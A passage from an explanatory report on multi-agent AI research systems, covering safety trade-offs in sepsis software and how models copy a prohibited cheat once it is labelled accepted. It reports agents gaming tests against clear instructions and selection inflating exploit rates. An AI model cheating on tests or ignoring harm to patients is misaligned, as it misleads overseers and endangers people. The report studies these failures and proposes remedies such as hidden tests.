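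Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. It also worked on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which improved only partly.

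These tasks tested a trade-off between two stated goals, so a less safe result is not necessarily gaming. But dividing the work also creates proxies. Each programmer can complete an assigned part correctly while nobody checks whether the whole system is safe for patients.

### Is the model at fault, or the system?

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as a separate component from the agents, so a developer can ask which component needs repair. With best-of-n selection, the developer can compare the rate of exploits in all attempts with the rate in the results that users receive. If exploits appear in one in 1,000 attempts but 63% of results, selection is the main problem. Halving the model's exploit rate would lower the 63% only to 39%, while a checker that caught 90% of exploits would lower it to 9.5%.

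A well-aligned model that checks its work carefully would make fewer mistakes like the faulty timer. But noticing them also takes skill, and enough attempts can turn even a very small error rate into a large one. The accidental exploit is therefore weak evidence of what the model was trying to do. So is the tiling program that worked only for some grid sizes, since the evaluator gave no credit for the others.

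Copying a prohibited cheat, by contrast, counts against a model's alignment. Vaid's agents had clear instructions, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed them in the same situation, so the system did not force the models to cheat. Some of the models that copied may have believed that the "accepted" label showed what the people in charge wanted. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1's copying fell from 86% to 44%, though GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, one DeepSeek agent openly told its user that it had followed "the team's established practice", which is what a misinformed agent might do.

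The system is still partly responsible, because the same model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone cheated in nearly every case after seeing an accepted cheat. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed this. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would make a cheat less likely to become an approved example.

The teams that built the sepsis software are harder to judge. A programmer who stays within an assigned part may be following instructions sensibly, but not if it notices that the software is missing sick patients and ignores the problem. The same models behaved more safely when they worked alone, and putting one agent in charge of safety helped restore that behaviour. This suggests that the models were not simply indifferent to patients, although models that care only about their assigned job could behave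 the same way.
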